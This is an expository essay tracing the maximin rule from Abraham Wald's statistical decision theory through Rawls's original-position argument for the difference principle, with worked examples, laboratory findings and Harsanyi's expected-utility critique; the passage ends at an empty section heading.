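# The Maximin Rule from Wald to Rawls and Harsanyi's Critique

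## What does the maximin rule say, and why did Wald use it?

The maximin rule is a principle of decision theory, the study of how to choose when the result depends on things the chooser does not know. A chooser who follows it picks an act whose worst possible outcome is at least as good as that of any other available act. The name is short for "maximise the minimum". Statisticians tend to count losses, so they call the same rule minimax and choose the act whose largest possible loss is smallest. The mathematician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistics around the rule between 1939 and 1950 because he wanted a way to choose without assigning probabilities to the unknown facts. It became famous outside statistics mostly because the philosopher John Rawls later appealed to it in his theory of justice. Wald took the minimum over the ways the world might be for a single chooser, whereas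 a rule that looks to the worst-off person in a society takes it over people.

### The rule and its rivals

A decision problem starts with a list of acts and a list of states. A state is a way the world might be, which the chooser does not control. Each act has one outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the chooser values it. Maximin uses only the order of the utilities, so any scale that ranks the outcomes correctly will do. Most rival rules also use the sizes of the differences between utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave these differences their usual meaning through gambles. For example, an outcome has utility 12, halfway between 4 and 20, if the chooser is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a fair coin between the outcomes worth 4 and 20.

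Here is a problem with two acts and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Act B | 4 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Maximin picks A because 5 is better than 4. This choice means giving up a possible gain of 15 to avoid a possible drop of 1, and it would be the same if the 20 were 20 million.

Whether that is sensible seems to depend on what the chooser knows about the states. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when the chooser knows the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of *uncertainty* when the chooser does not. Under risk, the standard advice is to maximise expected utility, the average of an act's utilities weighted by the probabilities of the states. If state 1 has probability p, act A has an expected utility of 5 and act B has one of 4p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 16p. B's is higher whenever p is below 15/16, so someone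 who maximises expected utility takes A only when nearly certain of state 1.

Under uncertainty there is no p to put into the formula, and maximin is one of several rules that do without it. The equal-probability rule treats the states as equally likely, which makes B worth 12 and A worth 5. The statistician Leonard Savage put forward minimax regret in 1951, and Sinn (1980) traces it also to Niehans in 1948. An act's regret is how far it falls short of the best act for the state that obtains, and the rule favours the act with the smallest maximum regret. That act is B, whose maximum regret is 1 (4 against 5 in state 1), while A's is 15 (5 against 20 in state 2). The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, which here favours B if the best outcome gets a weight above 1/16.

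Maximin is therefore the only rule in this table that picks A, unless Hurwicz's chooser is almost wholly a pessimist. But the other rules have problems too. The equal-probability rule depends on how finely the states are divided. If state 1 is split into sixteen states with the same payoffs, B's average over the seventeen states falls to about 4.94, and the rule picks A even though the problem hasn't changed. Minimax regret depends on which other acts are available. If we add an act C that pays 25 in state 1 and −5 in state 2, the largest regrets become 20 for A, 21 for B and 25 for C. The recommendation then moves from B to A because of an act that nobody is going to choose. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and grants that it is absurd to say a rule of this kind selects the best act. He defended minimax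 regret only as a rule of thumb.

Maximin has neither defect, and Hurwicz found a more general reason why a chooser without probabilities might look only at extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his theorem. Suppose a chooser's preferences are transitive and respect dominance in a weak sense (an act that does better in every state is better). Suppose also that the preferences don't depend on which outcome occurs in which state, and don't change if two states are merged when each act has the same outcome in both. Then the chooser must be indifferent between any two acts with the same best and the same worst outcome, whatever their other outcomes.

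This result is surprisingly strong given how mild its conditions look. It implies that an act with payoffs of 0, 1 and 1 in three states must tie with an act with payoffs of 0, 0 and 1, although the first act is better in the second state and equal in the others. Anyone who prefers the first act has to give up one of the conditions.

### Wald's theory of statistical decisions

Wald came to statistics late, after working as a geometer in Vienna. He lost his post at an economic research institute there after the Nazi takeover of 1938 and moved to the United States. He worked at Columbia University until he died in an air crash in India in December 1950. Statisticians at the time had separate theories for estimating quantities and testing hypotheses. Freeman (2008) recounts in *Abraham Wald* that Wald's 1939 paper was the first to treat both formally as cases of one problem, deciding what to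 do under uncertainty.

The set-up goes like this. There is an unknown quantity θ, say the share of defective shells in a shipment. The statistician will observe some data x, perhaps the results of testing fifty shells, and must then take a decision d, such as accepting or rejecting the shipment. A *loss function* W(θ, d) states how bad decision d is when θ is the true value. Wald held that fixing this function was no business of mathematics or statistics, though one could often do it in money. A *decision function* δ is a complete plan, settled in advance, which assigns a decision to every possible set of data: "reject if more than three of the fifty fail" is one. Since the data vary by chance, so does the loss, and Wald judged a plan by its expected loss at each value of θ:

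R(θ, δ) = E_θ[W(θ, δ(x))].

Wald called this quantity the *risk* of the plan, and in the full theory he added the expected cost of collecting the data. His use of the word is unrelated to the contrast between risk and uncertainty. The probabilities in R are the known chances of seeing various data for a given value of θ, but θ itself remains uncertain.

A plan's risk R(θ, δ) depends on θ, and in general no plan has the lowest risk at every θ. Accepting every shipment, for example, has the lowest risk when the shells are good but a very high risk when they are bad. If the statistician has a prior distribution, that is, probabilities for the values of θ before seeing the data, they can choose the plan with the lowest average risk, which Wald called a *Bayes solution*. But he thought that often no such distribution exists, or that the statistician does not know it. The share of defects in a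 given shipment, for instance, is a fixed number, not a random one. For those cases he offered the *minimax solution*, the plan δ for which the largest value of R(θ, δ), over all θ, is as small as possible.

Wald described this as a game against Nature. The statistician picks δ, Nature picks θ, and Nature wins whatever the statistician loses. Von Neumann had analysed such two-person zero-sum games in 1928 and proved that, when players may randomise, the largest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on their average loss. Freeman notes that scholars disagreed about how much von Neumann influenced Wald, and Savage thought the influence was probably large. Wald's 1939 paper already contained the minimax solution. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald knew von Neumann's work when he lived in Europe but cast the statistical problem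 as a game only in 1945, after von Neumann and Morgenstern had published their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

The game leads to a theorem connecting minimax and Bayes solutions. A prior is *least favourable* if it maximises the statistician's expected loss when she makes her best reply; it is Nature's best randomised strategy. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, gives a version of the theorem that assumes losses are bounded and the set of decisions is compact. Here the distance between two decisions is the greatest difference between their losses at any θ, and compactness means roughly that a finite list of decisions can approximate the whole set as closely as one likes. Under these conditions, a minimax solution exists, and it is a Bayes solution against any least favourable prior. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, a paper with the same title as his later book,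 proved that minimax solutions exist under considerably weaker conditions than he had first assumed.

In the small table, Nature can limit the chooser's expected utility most by making state 1 at least 15/16 probable, since the chooser can then get no more than 5. Act A is a best reply to those priors and no others. So a person who picks A by maximin, while claiming to have no idea which state obtains, acts just like someone who is nearly certain of state 1. Wald said repeatedly that he used priors as mathematical devices for finding good plans, and he did not think such a choice revealed hidden beliefs. Still, the theorem naturally leads critics to ask why anyone should act on those priors in particular.

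Wald defends the rule only briefly in his 1950 book. He concedes that one can hardly suppose Nature wishes to maximise the statistician's risk, but argues that since Nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk". Elsewhere in the book he calls minimax a reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or is unknown. Giocoli describes the defence as timid and the commitment as incomplete, which seems right, since Wald cared mainly about the mathematics the rule made possible. He did see one practical merit in it. In many problems the minimax plan has the same risk at every θ, so the statistician can state the risk exactly without knowing the true θ.

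Savage tried to find a better justification for the rule. Giocoli reports that in a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage argued that an individual always has some opinion about the states and so does not need the rule, but that a group whose members hold different opinions might. The group would reach a fair sort of compromise by minimizing the largest loss that any member expects, given that member's own opinion. This idea is appealing, but the worst case is now taken over people and their opinions. The argument is about what members of a group owe one another, so it gives a lone statistician facing an unknown θ no reason to use the rule.

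### Loss, or mere lack of gain?

The choice minimax gives also depends on what "loss" means. If loss means negative payoff, minimax is the same rule as maximin and picks A in the table. If it means the shortfall from the best possible payoff in the true state, minimax is the regret rule and picks B. Savage insisted on the second meaning and called the first ultrapessimistic.

He used an example from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. Someone watches a coin of unknown bias land n times and must then name a number q between 0 and 1. If the next toss is heads, the fine is (1 − q)², and if it is tails, the fine is q². Always choosing q = ½ makes the largest expected fine as small as possible, whatever the earlier tosses were, because a fair coin is the hardest to predict and any other answer has a higher expected fine against it. Under this rule, a person who has seen a thousand heads in a row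 should still say ½. The regret version subtracts the part of the fine that nobody could have avoided, and its solution does depend on the earlier tosses.

### An objection from within statistics

Even when loss is read as regret, the rule can still give poor results. In a review of *Statistical Decision Functions*, Robbins (1951) suspected that minimax solutions would be of little interest to statisticians. He pointed to the simple problem of estimating a coin's chance of heads from n tosses, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the observed share of heads, and the minimax estimate moves that share slightly towards ½. With 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate has a lower risk only if the true chance lies between about 0.46 and 0.54, and even then the risk is less than 1 per cent lower. If the true chance is 0.8, its risk is more than 50 per cent higher than that of the usual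 estimate. Few people would choose the minimax estimate unless they already believed the coin was close to fair.

One response is to limit the worst-case risk rather than minimize it. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed that the statistician consider only plans whose largest risk exceeds the minimax value by no more than a set amount, and choose the one with the lowest average risk under a guessed prior. This keeps most of the protection but requires a prior, which Wald had wanted to do without.

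A second problem that Robbins published in 1951 is harder to answer, because the better plan in it needs no prior. A statistician observes one number x from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is either +1 or −1, and must guess which. Under the minimax rule, the statistician guesses +1 if x is positive and −1 if x is negative. The probability of error is 0.1587 whichever mean is true, which is the chance that a normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. The rule is hard to fault for a single guess.

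Suppose there are a thousand such problems, with no known connection between them, and the loss is the share of wrong guesses. Guessing each mean from the sign of its observation is still the minimax rule, because it is the best reply to a prior that sets each mean by a fair coin toss, and its expected error rate is 0.1587 whatever the means are. But this rule makes no use of the share p of means that are +1, which the statistician can estimate because the average of all the observations will be close to 2p − 1. For a given p, the rule with the fewest expected errors is to guess +1 when x exceeds ½ ln((1 − p)/p). Robbins proposed putting the estimated p into that formula.

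If the means split evenly, the cutoff is near zero and the alternative does slightly worse than the sign rule because of error in its estimate of p. The difference is less than one extra error on average over the thousand problems. If 90 per cent of the means have the same sign, the alternative makes about 70 errors and the sign rule about 159. At 99 per cent, the alternative makes about 10 and the sign rule still makes about 159. As the number of problems grows, the alternative's worst-case disadvantage in error rate shrinks towards zero, while its gains elsewhere remain. The statistician assumes nothing about p in advance, so even someone who shares all of Wald's doubts about priors has good reason to reject the minimax rule here.

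## Why did Rawls appeal to maximin in the original position?

Robbins could improve on the minimax rule because a thousand separate guesses let the statistician learn something about the unknown facts. John Rawls considered a choice made only once and without data. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He thought maximin was a good guide to this choice, though a poor one for most decisions under uncertainty.

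### The original position

In the imagined situation Rawls called the *original position*, the parties must agree unanimously and permanently on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economy. Behind a *veil of ignorance*, they don't know their class, talents, aims in life, or even whether they enjoy taking risks, but they do know general facts about psychology and economics. Each party tries to do as well as possible, without envying the others. Since they don't know what they will want from life, they judge their prospects by *primary goods*, the things Rawls presumed every rational person wants, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

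Nobody has ever made this agreement, so it cannot bind anyone as a contract does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the agreement is meant to help people work out what their convictions about justice commit them to. If the set-up captures those convictions correctly, people who hold them have reason to accept whatever the parties would choose.

Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last requirement is the *difference principle*. The least advantaged are a group, such as unskilled workers, rather than the unluckiest individual. The liberties have priority, so a society may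 not restrict them to raise incomes. The main alternative the parties consider is the average utility principle, which ranks social arrangements by the mean utility of their members.

### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls used maximin to organise his argument. He observed that his two principles are the ones people would choose if an enemy were going to assign them their places in society. Wald had likewise thought it reasonable to act as if Nature were hostile. But Rawls's parties know of no enemy, and he did not want them to reason from a false premise, so he needed another reason for their caution.

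He illustrated the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which guarantees at least $500. The other rules also select decision 3. If the circumstances are equally likely, its average gain is about $633, compared with about $433 for each of the other decisions, and its maximum regret is the smallest. So the table shows how maximin works but gives no reason to prefer it to the other rules.

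Rawls based his appeal to maximin on three conditions from the economist William Fellner. The chooser must have reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities. They must care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures. And the options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. The case for maximin is strongest when all three conditions hold completely.

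Rawls thought that the original position came very close to meeting the conditions under which maximin is reasonable. The parties have no evidence about what kind of society they live in or what place they occupy, and they cannot even list the possibilities. They must also be able to defend their choice to their descendants, which makes a gamble on guesswork harder to excuse. The two principles already guarantee equal liberties and, Rawls argued, a satisfactory standard of living, so parties who rank liberty above wealth have little reason to risk these for further gains. He admitted that this step depends on the rest of the book, where he tries to show that the minimum is satisfactory. The alternatives could also have terrible results. The average utility principle may permit serious restrictions on some people's liberty, if not slavery or serfdom, whenever others gain enough.

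Rawls took the case for average utility seriously and reconstructed it. In his version, a newcomer can enter any of several societies and assumes an equal chance of becoming each of a society's n members, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. The newcomer's expected utility is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the society's average utility. Rawls replied that nothing the parties know supports the assumption of equal chances, a claim the economist John Harsanyi would dispute. He also doubted that the sum means anything. An ordinary expectation weighs outcomes by one person's aims, but here each term reflects a different person's aims, and the chooser has none of their own. Utilitarians may answer that oppression hardly ever maximises utility in practice. Rawls thought the parties would rather secure their liberties outright than let them depend on an uncertain calculation.

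### A penny against a billion dollars

Rawls himself raised the obvious objection that the difference principle seems to make the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He showed that maximin has the same problem, using a series of tables, one for each whole number n.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | n |
| Row 2 | 1/n | 1 |

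Maximin selects row 2 every time. When n is 100, this gives up a chance at 100 to guarantee at least 0.01. Row 1 has the higher expected value as long as state 1 is less than 9,900 times as likely as state 2. Rawls agreed that at some point in the series it becomes irrational to choose row 2.

Rawls replied that such cases cannot arise in a society that also satisfies his other principles. Higher rewards for the better-off pay for training and encourage effort, which also improves the prospects of the worst-off. Open access to education and jobs increases the supply of skilled people, which tends to narrow the gap. Very large inequalities should therefore not last in a competitive economy.

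This is plausible against the billion-dollar case. But Rawls conceded that gains at the top help the worst-off only up to a point, and the difference principle starts to forbid such gains past that point. Suppose a tax on earners pays for grants to the worst-off. Earners work less as the rate rises, so pre-tax earnings are 100(1 − t) billion dollars at a rate of t. The grants total 100t(1 − t) billion dollars, which peaks at $25 billion when the rate is 50 per cent. At 49 per cent, earners would keep $26.01 billion instead of $25 billion, and the grants would fall to $24.99 billion. The difference principle forbids the cut, so earners forgo $1.01 billion to spare the worst-off a loss of $10 million. This economy is not unusual. Whenever the prospects of the worst-off rise smoothly to a peak, the curve is nearly flat at the top, and a small step past it lowers those prospects very little compared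 with what others gain.

It is also a little awkward for Rawls to rely on economic facts here, since he faults utilitarians for relying on them to rule out slavery. He saw the parallel and answered that his own theory depends on such facts less. That may be true of the liberties, but his reply about the difference principle depends on them almost entirely. Anyone who accepts the tax example still has to explain why the worst-off should be able to block a gain a hundred times larger than their loss.

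### A rule for choice and a criterion for distribution

Critics such as Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow read Rawls as deriving the difference principle from an extreme dislike of uncertainty. Rawls tried to correct this reading in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He called the maximin equity criterion and the maximin rule for choice "two very different things", and set out to defend the criterion without using the rule.

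The equity criterion ranks social arrangements by how well the worst-off group does. It takes the minimum over people, and even a government that knew exactly who was who could apply it. The choice rule takes the minimum over possible states of the world. The two are easy to confuse in the original position because the parties do not know who they are, so being an unskilled worker is one of the possible states.

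The criterion needs a refinement to handle ties. Suppose three groups have incomes of 10, 20 and 60 under one arrangement and 10, 30 and 60 under another. The bare criterion ranks the two as equal because the worst-off do equally well, even though the second is better for the middle group and worse for nobody. *Leximin*, or lexical maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off group, and then the next, until it finds a difference. Rawls stated both a simple and a lexical version of the difference principle. Shenoy and Martin proved that the two are equivalent if *chain connection* holds, which means roughly that whatever raises the prospects of the worst-off also raises those of the groups in between. Leximin makes no difference to the tax example, because the worst-off lose something there.

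In his other paper of that year, *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* (1974), Rawls split his argument into two comparisons, which he worked out fully in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). In one, the parties choose between his two principles and the average utility principle on its own. He kept maximin as a rule of thumb for this comparison, but put less weight on the parties' lack of probabilities and more on the stakes. The parties act as trustees for citizens, and he thought no responsible trustee would risk someone's freedom of religion for a higher income. He also thought they could not agree in good faith to terms that citizens might be unable to live by, a worry he called the *strains of commitment*.

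This brings the argument closer to expected utility than the word "maximin" suggests. Suppose the two principles guarantee a life with utility 100, while the average utility principle leads either to 101 or, with probability p, to an intolerable life with utility 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 101(1 − p), which is below 100 if p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Anyone who values the outcomes this way can refuse the gamble without being especially pessimistic. They do need some reason to think that p isn't far below 1 per cent, so the argument still depends partly on ignorance of the probabilities. Rawls accepted that a utility function of this shape could describe his view. He denied that this made him a utilitarian, because the function would express the needs of free and equal citizens rather than people's actual preferences. But then the argument depends mostly on the steep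 drop in utility below the guaranteed level, and he had little to say to someone who thinks that enough money can make up for a lost liberty.

In the other comparison, the rival keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunities, adds a decent social minimum, and only then maximises average utility. Rawls called this *restricted utility*. Nobody under it faces an intolerable outcome, so the parties no longer run the grave risk that made maximin reasonable. Rawls accepted that maximin therefore strongly supports the equal liberties but gives little support to the difference principle, the part of his theory that most resembles maximin. He later called his failure in 1971 to explain this a serious fault.

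### Reciprocity and stability

The difference principle, then, rests mainly on an idea about how citizens should treat one another. Rawls imagined two groups starting from an equal division of income and wealth. Both can accept inequalities that make both better off. Eventually the prospects of the worse-off group reach a peak, beyond which the better-off can gain only if the worse-off lose. Average utility may keep rising for a while past the peak, but the difference principle permits no further inequality. In the tax example the peak is the 50 per cent rate. Rawls would answer the hundredfold gain by saying that the better-off did not deserve their talents or their start in life, and should not profit from them at the expense of people with worse luck.

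This reason is about fairness, not uncertainty. It is less clear whether it singles out the peak. Even well past the peak, the worse-off might still have far more than under equal division, so a milder form of reciprocity, which requires only that everyone gain compared with equality, would allow the tax cut. Rawls granted that his condition was not the only appropriate one, though he found it hard to imagine another.

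He also argued that the difference principle would make for a more stable society. Under restricted utility, people at the bottom must accept less for their whole lives so that people who already have more can have even more. That takes a great deal of sympathy, and Rawls thought people were much more willing to return a benefit than to make such sacrifices. A decent minimum might prevent revolt, but he feared it would leave the poor withdrawn and cynical, with no sense that the society's principles were theirs. He also expected disputes over how to measure average utility.

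These are predictions, and the evidence for them is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* cites how little the poorest citizens of modern welfare states take part in politics. But restricted utility, as Rawls defined it, includes fair opportunities and equal political influence, which those states arguably do not provide. Rawls judged the outcome "less clear and decisive" than in the comparison with average utility alone, and conceded that in practice the two social minimums might be much the same.

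### Choices behind a laboratory veil

Some social scientists thought that experiments could show what people would choose behind a veil. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested whether groups would agree on a principle and whether it would be the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reported on 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

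The five members of each group read about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average with a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. In the basic design, they then practised on sample income distributions. One ranged from $12,000 to $32,000, and another from $15,000 to $21,000. After each practice choice, a random draw assigned the participant to an income class, which paid $1 for every $10,000. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which summarises the results for 34 groups, notes that participants did not know the exact probabilities of the classes in these rounds.

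The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average, and in most sessions had to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The chosen principle would select a distribution that the members had not seen, and another draw would assign their places in it. If they failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Only 7 of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters ended the session at the first impasse.

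Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78 per cent) chose a high average with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average without a floor, and one chose the difference principle. The floor won easily at all four universities. Participants said they did not want anyone to go hungry, but worried that a very high floor would discourage work and take too much from people who had earned more. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher Richard Hare, who had objected that Rawls's arguments really support insuring against calamity, for which a floor is enough.

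The result counts against the idea that self-interest behind a veil leads ordinary people to the difference principle. It bears much less on Rawls's use of maximin to defend the basic liberties, because nobody in the laboratory could lose a liberty. In the practice example, the worst outcome was a payment of $1.20 instead of $1.50. The experimenters also tried lower floors and losses from a $40 credit, and found no significant effect on the floor groups set, though each comparison involved only a handful of groups. The laboratory choice therefore resembles the one between the difference principle and restricted utility, where Rawls agreed that maximin does not apply.

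The veil was also thinner than Rawls's, since participants still knew their own values, and a group's general attitude to redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation in the floors. Rawls's parties are theoretical constructs, and he treated how well real people could play their role as a separate question. A single session also cannot test what it is like to live under a principle for a lifetime, which is the subject of his argument from stability. Still, that argument depends on what citizens could willingly affirm, and Rawls conceded that the difference principle might have little public support. It is a difficulty for Rawls that so many groups, with time to talk and an incentive to be fair, preferred something so close to the alternative he was trying to rule out.

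## Does Harsanyi's case for expected utility defeat maximin?

The laboratory groups rejected the difference principle out of a mixture of sympathy and common sense. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that strictly rational people would reject it too. He accepted the original position, and had used a very similar device before Rawls did. But he thought anyone in it should maximise expected utility, which leads to the average utility principle. He criticised maximin both as a rule for choosing under uncertainty and as a rule for dividing goods between people, and the two criticisms need separate answers.

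### A flight to Chicago

Harsanyi imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, with a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Because death is worse than a poor job, someone following maximin stays in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that a person who lived this way could never cross a street.

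Suppose death has a utility of 0, the poor job 0.9 and the good job 1. If the chance of a crash is p, flying has an expected utility of 1 − p, so someone who maximises expected utility flies whenever p is below 0.1. A maximin chooser flies only if p is zero.

According to Harsanyi, maximin's underlying fault is that it violates *continuity*. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) lists continuity among the axioms of expected utility theory. If the Chicago job is better than the New York job, and the New York job is better than death, continuity requires that some gamble between the Chicago job and death, with a small enough chance of death, be better than the New York job. Maximin violates this axiom because the value of flying drops from 1 to 0 as soon as p rises above zero.

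Harsanyi's flight example seems decisive against maximin as a rule for all choices, but neither Wald nor Rawls proposed it as one. Wald averaged losses over the known chances and took the worst case only over the unknown θ. A traveller who knows the crash rate and follows Wald would work out 1 − p and get on the plane. The example also fails two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin. Death is an outcome the traveller can hardly accept, but the accident statistics are reliable, and the traveller cares a great deal about what Chicago offers above the minimum.

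Harsanyi agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought it does so only when maximising expected utility would lead to the same decisions or ones about as good. If he is right, Rawls's conditions identify the cases where maximin does no harm, and we still have no case where we need it.

A defender of Rawls could reject continuity, at least for the basic liberties. Losing one's freedom of conscience might be so bad that no gain in income justifies any risk of it. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, considers this the most natural Rawlsian response. He argues that it fails as a defence of the difference principle but may support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberties. One worry about rejecting continuity is that people run very small risks with the things they care about most. Daskal's example is someone who takes a painkiller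 for a headache despite a slim chance that it will interfere with a lifelong project.

Even rejecting continuity doesn't lead to maximin. A person who ranks liberty above any amount of income should make the loss of liberty as improbable as possible, which requires using probabilities. If every option carries some risk of the same loss, maximin treats a 1 per cent risk and a 50 per cent risk alike. Arrow (1973) also observed, in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, that if everyone ranks liberty first, adding up their satisfactions will put liberty first as well.

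### Medicine and schooling

Harsanyi's next cases involve no uncertainty. The minimum is now the worst-off person's position rather than the worst possible outcome of a choice, so these cases are objections to the difference principle, whatever one thinks about maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty.

Harsanyi imagines a doctor with two patients critically ill with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from the drug. Harsanyi claims that the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two, while common sense favors treating the patient the drug would help more.

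Harsanyi's conclusion about this case depends on how we measure each patient's position. Suppose we count only the life each has left, say 40 years for one and six months for the other. Whoever goes without the drug gets almost nothing, so the minimum is about the same either way, and leximin then favours the patient who would gain 40 years. Harsanyi's conclusion does follow if we judge whole lives and the cancer has already made one of them worse. It is also unclear whether Rawls's index of primary goods would count the cancer at all. Arrow raised this problem with the example of a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe as other people. The haemophiliac would not be as well off as others with the same income, but if the index includes health, we must decide how much wealth health is worth.

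The education case avoids these complications. Two people have all they need materially, and society has resources left over for one of them. It could teach higher mathematics to the first, who has exceptional talent and longs to learn it, or train the second, who has a severe intellectual disability and might learn to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off whatever happens, so his small benefit comes first under the difference principle. The same holds if slightly improving one such person's condition means that many brilliant students get no higher education.

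Rawls defended this priority by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi answered that we treat someone merely as a means when we use their body or abilities without proper concern for them, not when we deny them resources they had no prior claim to. If denying such resources did count, applying the difference principle would mean treating the students merely as means.

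In 1974 Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and that he did not intend it to apply to a doctor's patients or a university's students. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" and first enlarged his examples. A country must decide whether its scarce medical staff should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. It may also have to choose between educating several hundred thousand gifted students and training several hundred thousand people with severe disabilities who would gain little. He then asked how many people must be involved before moral principles change.

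Asking for a number is a bit unfair, because Rawls was distinguishing the institutions that shape people's whole lives from the decisions people make within them, and even a small society has both. But health services and schools arguably are institutions that shape whole lives, so the enlarged cases still count against him. He could set them aside by assuming, as he did elsewhere, that all citizens can cooperate fully in society throughout their lives, but that would leave open what society owes to people who can't.

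The education case seriously weakens the idea that the worst-off have absolute priority, but it doesn't show that everyone's gains should count equally. A rule that gave extra but limited weight to the gains of the worst-off would also fund the mathematics education.

### Can a chooser do without probabilities?

Rawls gave his parties no probabilities because they have no evidence for any. Harsanyi thought that nobody can do without them. Suppose someone offers you, for free, either $100 if candidate X wins the next election or $100 if X does not win. It would be silly to refuse both. If you take the first bet, you act as if X's chance of winning is at least ½, and if you take the second, you act as if it is at most ½. Harsanyi argued that a maximin chooser likewise acts as if the worst possibility has a probability of one or nearly one, and that nothing could justify such a figure.

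A single choice shows less than this. With the utilities above, staying in New York is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a crash at 0.1 or more. A probability near one follows only because a maximin chooser would also stay in New York for a job barely better than death. Sometimes no probability fits the maximin choices, as with the two election bets. The worst case is that X loses in the first and that X wins in the second, and these can't both be nearly certain.

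In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a more general problem with inferring probabilities from bets. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has the chosen colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A. If they prefer black from A to black from B, they must think the probability of black from B is below ½. By the same reasoning, they must think the probability of red from B is also below ½, yet the two probabilities have to add up to one. Peres (2021) writes in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* that people often remain attracted to these choices even after they notice the inconsistency.

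A choice between the two election bets can't reveal this pattern, but adding a third bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads can. Someone who prefers the coin bet to both election bets has no single probability for X's victory, but would still take one of the election bets if they were the only options.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, worked out a rule that fits such people. The chooser has a set C of probability distributions instead of just one, and values an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

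V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

Suppose the chooser thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and assigns a utility of 1 to winning $100 and 0 to winning nothing. Each bet on B is then worth 0.3 and each bet on A 0.5. The rule is the same as ordinary expected utility when C contains a single distribution, and the same as Wald's rule when C contains every possible distribution.

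Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose this way exactly when their preferences satisfy certain axioms. These include transitivity, continuity and a condition that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't assume the full *independence* axiom, which requires that a preference between two acts survive when each is mixed with the same third act. They require this only when the third act gives the same prospect in every state.

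They weakened the axiom to allow for hedging. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person bets on black or on red from urn B. The chance of winning is ½ whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 0.5 even though each bet alone is worth 0.3. Under the full independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good bets could never be better than either one.

This answers a good deal of Harsanyi's case. If the chance of a crash might be anything up to one in 100,000, the lowest expected utility of flying is 0.99999, so the traveller goes to Chicago. So a person can be cautious and have no single probability in mind without behaving absurdly. But the rule becomes maximin only for someone who can't rule out any probability distribution, which may be true of Rawls's parties but is true of hardly anyone else.

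Harsanyi would have rejected the weaker axiom. In *Bayesian decision theory*, Harsanyi (1978) called the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, an absolutely compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. One can also object that anybody can turn urn B into an even chance by tossing a coin to pick the colour, so there is no reason to pay extra for urn A. This objection works only for people who can commit to the coin's choice, because once the coin has landed they hold a plain bet on urn B again. Whether rationality requires independence is still disputed, and the election bets don't settle it.

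### From equal chances to average utility

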